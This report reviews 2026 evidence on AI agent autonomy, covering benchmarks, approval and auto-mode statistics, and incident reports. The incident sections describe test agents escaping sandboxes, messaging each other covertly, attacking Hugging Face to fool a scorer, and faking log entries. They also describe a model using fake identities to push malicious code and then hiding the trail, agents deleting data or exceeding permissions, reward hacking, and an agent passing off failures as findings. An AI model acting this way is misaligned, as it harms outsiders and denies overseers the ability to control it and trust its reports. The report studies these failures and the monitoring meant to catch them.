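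*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's updated results, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of the results. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker at those that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, models are getting better at designing evaluations. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

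METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

Benchmarks may greatly overstate the length of the tasks that AI can complete in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. These ratios are rough. The benchmark horizons are extrapolated from Epoch's general index of capability, and Naam discusses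 the objection that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible. Even if the true ratio were much smaller, a lab would be wrong to assume that a model with a 12-hour benchmark horizon can do 12 hours of an employee's work.

Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work. In the October version of the test, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) applied the standards they would apply to an employee. The test had 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the word budget for an experiment too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

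In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

"None on any task" understates what the models can do, because Epoch had already removed chart-making from the test after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. A model that gets 82% of a task right can still save time if fixing the rest is faster than starting again. But somebody has to find the mistakes, which is harder when an agent treats one as a discovery. A lab that required a person to review an agent's results would often lose little on this kind of work, since the results need reviewing anyway.

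### How much survives with fewer permissions

Coding tests already use a form of isolation, because the agent works on a copy of a project and testers score the result without putting it into a live product. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what an isolated agent can do, as long as it can edit and run code inside its sandbox.

Read-only access would reduce capability more, because the agent could not edit the code or run tests that write files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving a task, after controlling for scaffold, programming language and run length. That would raise a 50% chance of success to about 67%. The true benefit may be smaller, because an agent that reaches a final test may already have been doing well.

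Some narrower restrictions may barely reduce capability. In *HarnessX*, the scaffold stopped agents from changing the test files, and most failures were then incomplete fixes rather than attempts to cheat the test. A coding agent seldom needs to rewrite the tests used to grade its work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*'s 30-second limit on commands didn't noticeably reduce K3's success, but that scaffold also had fewer tools, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the limit.

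There is less evidence about human involvement. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. People who stay involved can therefore still benefit from a better agent. But both groups had a person in charge, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster or slower an agent would have been alone.

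To measure what a restriction costs, a lab would need three scores for the same model on the same tasks, with the same computing budget:

share of the benefit kept = (restricted score − score without tools) ÷ (unrestricted score − score without tools)

If a model solved 20% of the tasks without tools, 50% in a sandbox and 60% with full access, the sandbox would keep three quarters of the gain from full access. The scores above don't include all three numbers for any model, so they can't show how much of Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, for example, depends on internet access.

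How long human approval takes depends on what people have to approve. If a person spent ten seconds on each of the 4,000 tool calls that Kimi K2.6 can make in one task, approval would take about 11 hours. If only 2% of the calls needed approval, it would take about 13 minutes. When 10,000 agents search for a proof, people can set the budget, keep the agents in a sandbox and examine the result, but they can't approve each step.

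## Observations of agents in ordinary use

In everyday work, people often let agents run without approving each step, and they nearly always approve when asked. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own coding agent, Claude Code, and of its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Counts of ordinary use help show how common the failures in incident reports are. Ten reports of deleted files in a month would be alarming if agents had done a thousand jobs, but much less so if they had done a billion.

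### How long agents run alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns lasted in Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn ran from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn took about 45 seconds, and only the longest turns had grown much. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

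Anthropic compares this with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The steady rise supports this, because if better models alone had caused it, it should have jumped with each release. But METR counts hours of human work and Anthropic counts minutes of elapsed time, so the size of the gap is unknown. The gap may also be smaller than it looks if, as Naam argues, benchmarks overstate the length of the tasks that models can do in real jobs.

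Runs have become longer since then. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions under a new default setting. In one example, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and by 5 a.m. it had produced three proposed code changes. The source is marketing material, so the example shows what is possible but may not be typical.

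A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and occasionally more than 100. People who knew the subject well got about 12 actions from each prompt, compared with five for novices. Their sessions also ended in success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, about twice as often. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a smooth session may make its user look more expert.

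The follow-up also found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. This shift probably makes mistakes more harmful, because a change to a running system may take effect immediately, whereas people can review code before anyone runs it.

### What people do with approval requests

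During the February study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

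That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Much of this is ordinary management rather than harm prevention. Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it, but nobody measured whether it stopped at the right moments.

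Agents had less human supervision on harder tasks. In the API data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks.

People can also approve an agent's actions with little review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them, so they do object when a request gives them something substantial to consider. But many had largely stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands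 automatically, usually one broad enough to permit almost anything.

Anthropic tested how much protection users' clicks on permission requests provide. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which another model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or outside the user's instructions.

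| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

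The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer protecting a live database would probably do better. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. It made auto mode the default for individual and team plans a week after publishing the results, so the February figures on approvals describe a product that now works differently. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on a person to approve hundreds of routine commands, though much weaker evidence against having a person review a few important ones. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto, for example, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks every call by hand when he works on production infrastructure.

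People may also defer to agents on questions that need expert judgment. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes an October 2026 trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) analysed a dataset with a coding agent and recommended a policy. At each of four analytical choices, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

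Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error here. But the result means an expert's signature on an agent's analysis may add little independent checking, even when the expert believes the judgment was their own.

### How much of the work is risky

For the February study, Anthropic also randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

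Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk but 7.7 for autonomy. The riskiest example, at 6.0, was building hidden code to steal passwords for software services, though Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests. Anthropic also can't tell from a single call whether a trade happened. The researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit.

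The figure of 0.8% is easy to misread. Sending an email to a customer is irreversible but usually exactly what somebody wanted, so the figure measures how often a mistake would be permanent, not how often agents make one. It is also a rate per action, and agents take many actions. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a 50-call task would be

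1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33

If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a task with 4,000 calls, the number Kimi K2.6 can make, would contain 32 irreversible actions on average. Such actions cluster in certain jobs, so some agents would take none and others many. Sampling by call also gives most weight to agents that make a lot of small edits. The share of agents that ever do something irreversible could therefore be far higher than 0.8%.

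Anthropic can't reliably link its customers' API calls into sessions, so it judged each call separately. That leaves out one of the dangers Mitchell and colleagues emphasise, that several individually harmless actions can do damage together.

### Harms that somebody has counted

The August report comes closest to giving a rate of serious harm. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

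Those are shares of sessions that already looked suspicious, so the rate across all sessions must be much lower unless the flagging systems miss a great deal. The comparison between the two modes also depends on how often the systems flag each one, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious cases would then number 63 per million manual sessions and 72 per million auto-mode sessions, which reverses the ranking.

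Anthropic's internal incident log records cases in which agents deleted shared branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a production database. In another case, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. The agents were trying to finish their tasks and did more than the users had authorised. None was under attack or pursuing a plan of its own.

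Auto mode also stopped some actions that could have done much more harm. In one case, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics chips. In a third, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. Limiting the agents' permissions in advance could have prevented all three without slowing the agents' training or release.

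These near misses are on record because software blocked them and someone looked at the log. A developer who notices a bad command, cancels it and restores a file has little reason to tell anyone. A secret that an agent exposes may go unnoticed for months. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, but this is not a rate of harm, because the actions were stopped and some of them were probably safe.

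Another way to look for damage is to count how much of the agents' work people later undo. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of an Anthropic report on its own workforce, says that engineers deleted or reverted code written by agents no more often than code written by people. That is encouraging, but this measure misses security holes that nobody has found. Engineers at the company were also saving 5.1 times as many code changes per person in 2026 as in December 2025. At the same failure rate, each engineer would have about five times as many bad changes to find.

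Today's low rates of harm also depend on which tasks people delegate. An agent might cause harm in 0.1% of routine tasks and 1% of delicate ones. If users give it 95 routine tasks for every five delicate ones, the overall rate is 0.145%. If they later trust it with equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 0.55%, although the agent has not changed. A lab therefore can't assume that a good record in software will continue when it offers the same agent to hospitals or banks.

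### Whether the work gets done faster

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by staff. Output per person also rose, with employees writing more code, closing more sales and processing more contracts. The researchers followed the same people over time, so hiring more productive staff can't explain the rise. But the tools may not have caused all of it, because employees chose when to adopt them and may have been especially likely to do so when they were about to start a large project.

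Human attention was now the main limit. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to the Korean summary, about 80% of interactive session time was spent waiting for a person's input, and the share of work spent managing agents had risen from 10% to 22%. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

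Other companies seem to have the same problem but gain less from agents. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes human review as the stage that now slows software development. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French report on a developer study, says that review requests nearly doubled and reviews took 49% longer. The delay cancelled out the time saved writing code, and the developers produced no more finished software than before.

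This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, because saved code changes measure an intermediate stage of the work, not finished software. It also fits the METR experiment in which people with a better agent worked 1.8 times as fast. Their task was to speed up a program, which anyone can check with a timer.

Google DeepMind's experience matters because faster AI research could leave less time for safety work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that in October 2026 the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

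In an interview a month later, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal without speeding up progress if each advance takes more work than the last, and a lab can release models more often without improving them faster. The October statement deserves more weight because it refers to measurements. It also suggests that a rule requiring a person to be involved in every code change would have affected only about one change in eight at DeepMind.

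Scientists outside the labs describe a similar pattern. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026) reports a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck was moving to testing and checking. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and the survey covered AI in general, not only agents. But if checking now limits the work, a lab that slowed its agents somewhat would lose less than the agents' hours of activity suggest.

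### What outsiders can see

Nearly all of these figures come from companies studying their own users or staff. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data on real use, and that their published analyses often address questions the labs chose. In a pilot that year, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies and analyse the aggregate results. The company still collected the data, so the groups had to trust its collection.

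The AI Agent Index shows that most developers publish little about the safety of their agents. Its 2025 edition covers 30 prominent agents, using public information up to the end of that year and correspondence with developers. Half of the developers publish a general safety framework. But Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results.

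Missing safety evaluations matter most for the agents that act most autonomously. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Many agents run on another company's model, and that company's tests of the model do not cover the tools, memory and permissions that the agent's developer adds. This omission is serious because experiments have found that models can refuse a request in chat but act on it when given tools.

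The AI Agent Index also found that people may control an agent only at the start. Chat agents generally wait for the user after each turn, while browser agents offer few chances to intervene once they have begun. On business platforms, an employee typically sets up the agent step by step, but an event such as an incoming email may then start it without anyone involved.

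## Incident reports from 2026

The worst agent failures reported in 2026 happened during training and testing, not in ordinary use. Most came from cybersecurity tests, in which a tester asks an agent to break into a system and often turns off the finished product's filters. The reports are therefore good evidence of what agents can do under bad conditions, but it is hard to infer from them how often agents do these things.

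### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, whose website hosts public AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string that proves the break-in worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

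OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and they found ways to use it to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. OpenAI confirmed that figure, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

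OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so probably no more than about 6% of them ever used the board. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Agents later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

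The company had several earlier chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were passing messages, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. Engineers rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

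According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked and how to fool it, not to steal answers, as many people had assumed. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

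### The causes OpenAI gave

OpenAI attributes much of this to reward hacking that training had strengthened. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings for hidden files and settings increasingly often during the run.

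The test also gave agents no safe way to give up. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to find the board. Some of this may reflect time, since an agent that can't finish a task has longer to look around.

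Agents on the board picked up goals from one another. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. This resembles prompt injection, except that the misleading instruction came from another of OpenAI's agents. Some agents refused, and a few called the activity unethical and left the board.

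The remaining cause bears most directly on orchestration. OpenAI trains some of its models to hand work to other agents through an official tool. In past training records, it found rare cases in which agents without that tool had left notes in shared systems. Other agents found the notes and began to reply, and training reinforced the behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour generalised from multi-agent training, which rewards cooperation between agents.

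### Teamwork that training may have taught

If OpenAI is right, this is the strongest evidence so far for the critics of orchestration. The Hacker News post warned that records of successful orchestration would shape later models and that nobody knew how this would scale. Here, teaching agents to cooperate when asked may have made them cooperate when they were meant to work alone, and a lab can't remove that kind of trained behavior as easily as it can withdraw a tool.

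Cooperation also made the agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents, sometimes under pressure from a "recruiter", ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information. The group therefore reached several milestones that the investigators think no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even with much more time.

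The evidence for this cause is much weaker than the evidence for the attack. OpenAI inferred it from training records, and the outside investigators could not check it because their agreed scope excluded the model's training. At least part of the behaviour also has a simpler explanation. The research model trained during the weeks when agents could already use the first message board and get online, so training may have rewarded this trick directly. If so, better isolation during training might have prevented much of the problem without reducing multi-agent work.

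An experiment could help separate the two explanations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run ablation tests, which remove part of the training data and measure how the resulting model's behaviour changes. A model trained the same way but without multi-agent tasks would show how much those tasks matter. Until somebody runs this test, other labs that train models to direct teams, such as Moonshot, have good reason to check for the same habit but can't assume they will find it.

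### What the written reasoning revealed

The investigation also supports the other side of the argument. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The actions alone would have shown a break-in, but the reasoning also showed that the agents wanted to fool the scorer, that many recognised the attack was outside their task, and that they joined partly to help the other agents. If a large model had done the same thinking internally, without writing it out, investigators would have had much less evidence.

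Monitoring the models' readable reasoning might also have stopped the attack. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face, but the monitors weren't running on these tests. The estimate may be generous, since detecting an incident that has already happened is easier than recognising a new kind.

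Some of these agents learned to tamper with the log of their actions, which made it less reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, at least one entry showed a command or result that differed from what the computer had done. The fakes that the investigators noticed were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out better ones, which would be hard to see. OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately see.

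The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people, and discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. One wondered whether anybody recorded its thoughts. So the reasoning in those transcripts was more informative than the list of actions. Nobody knows whether a model that expected people to read its reasoning would be as open.

The independent report also has limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed on the questions with the three investigators and could remove confidential material, although they say they noted any important removals. They could not run the research model themselves. Because the transcripts were so long, they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

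### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month. To compare two simulated computer networks, it asked agents to break into them, running the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

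In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

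These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using its accounts, and agents in later runs found them. So OpenAI's agents were not the only ones to improvise a way of cooperating, although AISI doesn't attribute the behaviour to any particular kind of training.

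No agent escaped in this case. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what a capable attacker might do. It had also misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. The misconfigured prompts can't explain all of the rule-breaking, because Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

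It is unclear how far the agent believed its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that the GitHub website was probably genuine, but the agent still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise. AISI found the evidence mixed, and at the time of its report could not be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

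### Anthropic's own evaluations

Anthropic found four more incidents in its records, all from cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models in seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

The harm was more concrete than in the UK test. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 treated a real company with a similar name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after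 trying and failing to abandon its task, which fits OpenAI's point about agents with no way to give up.

In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic has since changed its view. Its researchers edited the evidence in the Mythos 5 transcript and reran the model from that point. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.

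Anthropic calls the problem biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when that could do harm. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter and went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

The Mythos 5 incident is the most awkward case for people who rely on readable reasoning, because it shows that reasoning can mislead a reviewer even when the model has not tried to hide it. Anthropic tried new monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behaviour in a model's reasoning. They would have missed the incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Other monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

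The four incidents also differ from the Hugging Face attack in that each run involved a single agent that did not try to contact others. Anthropic examined its training and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some training records but did not become more common as training went on, whereas OpenAI saw cheating increase. A lab that avoided multi-agent training could therefore still have had incidents like these, which complicates the case against orchestration.

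Anthropic's search gives a rough idea of how rare the four incidents were. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as severe as the four. Dividing four by 481 million would badly understate the risk in a cybersecurity test, because most of those transcripts gave the model no reason to attack anything. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

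### After OpenAI tightened its controls

On 18 August, OpenAI announced stronger isolation and monitoring for its tests. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task bypassed its internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. This was the first such escape that OpenAI had reported since the improvements (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The agent was in a training run, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI blamed a gap in its network controls and paused training for the second time in three months.

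Asking a chatbot for help did little damage compared with the attack in July. But OpenAI had just strengthened its defences after an incident that gave it good reason to be careful, and one agent still found a gap within five weeks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. If so, detecting an escape may not be enough to stop it.

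In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they reposted public information elsewhere online. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the incidents did not appear to expose nonpublic information. Other agents had used an old German wiki as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* quotes the company's explanation that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such events when nobody has broken into a system. The number of public cases therefore depends partly on what companies choose to disclose.

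The broadest count comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, published before any of the July incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information. According to The Decoder's summary, METR documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions by breaking out of sandboxes, giving themselves extra permissions, inventing results or covering their tracks. Because the cases came from several companies, one lab's methods are unlikely to explain them all. But the count can't be turned into a rate without a total number of tasks.

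Even these lesser cases can come close to doing real damage. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model in internal use that found some stuck programs and tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

### Whether fewer tools or permissions would have helped

In the debate about slowing agents, it matters whether each harm required tools and whether stricter permissions would have prevented it.

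| Incident | A model without tools | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Could have described an attack but not carried one out | Would have prevented it if the agents had shared no service and had no route to the internet |
| AISI's test | Could have written the deceptive messages, but a person would have had to send them | A short list of approved websites would probably have prevented it |
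| Anthropic's evaluations | Could not have uploaded software or entered a database | Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four |
| 20 September | Could not have contacted the chatbot | The restriction existed, but its enforcement had a gap |
| METR's 44 cases | Could have invented results in an ordinary chat | Would have prevented some escapes, but not false reports |

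Nearly all the harm to outsiders required tools, so the critics are right that tool access creates a danger that a chat model doesn't pose directly. The incidents give less support for building the same ability into the model's parameters instead. If OpenAI had trained a larger model on the same badly designed tasks and taken away its tools, the model might still have learned to cheat, and it would have been just as dangerous to anyone who later gave the tools back.

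The last column is less encouraging than it looks for labs that would rather restrict agents than stop building them, because OpenAI and Anthropic both thought they had already cut off their agents' internet access. OpenAI's agents found flaws that nobody knew about, and Anthropic's only had to use a connection that somebody had left open by mistake. Only AISI had knowingly given its agents the access they misused. At the two companies, a stricter written policy would have made no difference unless somebody had also checked that it worked.

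### Warning shot, rogue agents or a bad test

In an essay giving her personal view, Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. The reward hacks known six months earlier typically involved one agent editing a test so that it would pass, whereas in this attack a large group of agents worked for days on a shared plan to deceive. Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway from those earlier hacks to an AI takeover that begins inside a lab. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company.

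Cotra's forecast about hidden copies is fairly specific, and its six-month period ends in February 2027. "More than half the distance" is much harder to assess, because nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on a test to taking over a company. Cotra acknowledges that these agents made little effort to hide from people, but thinks they could easily have tried if they had been concerned with human investigators rather than a scorer.

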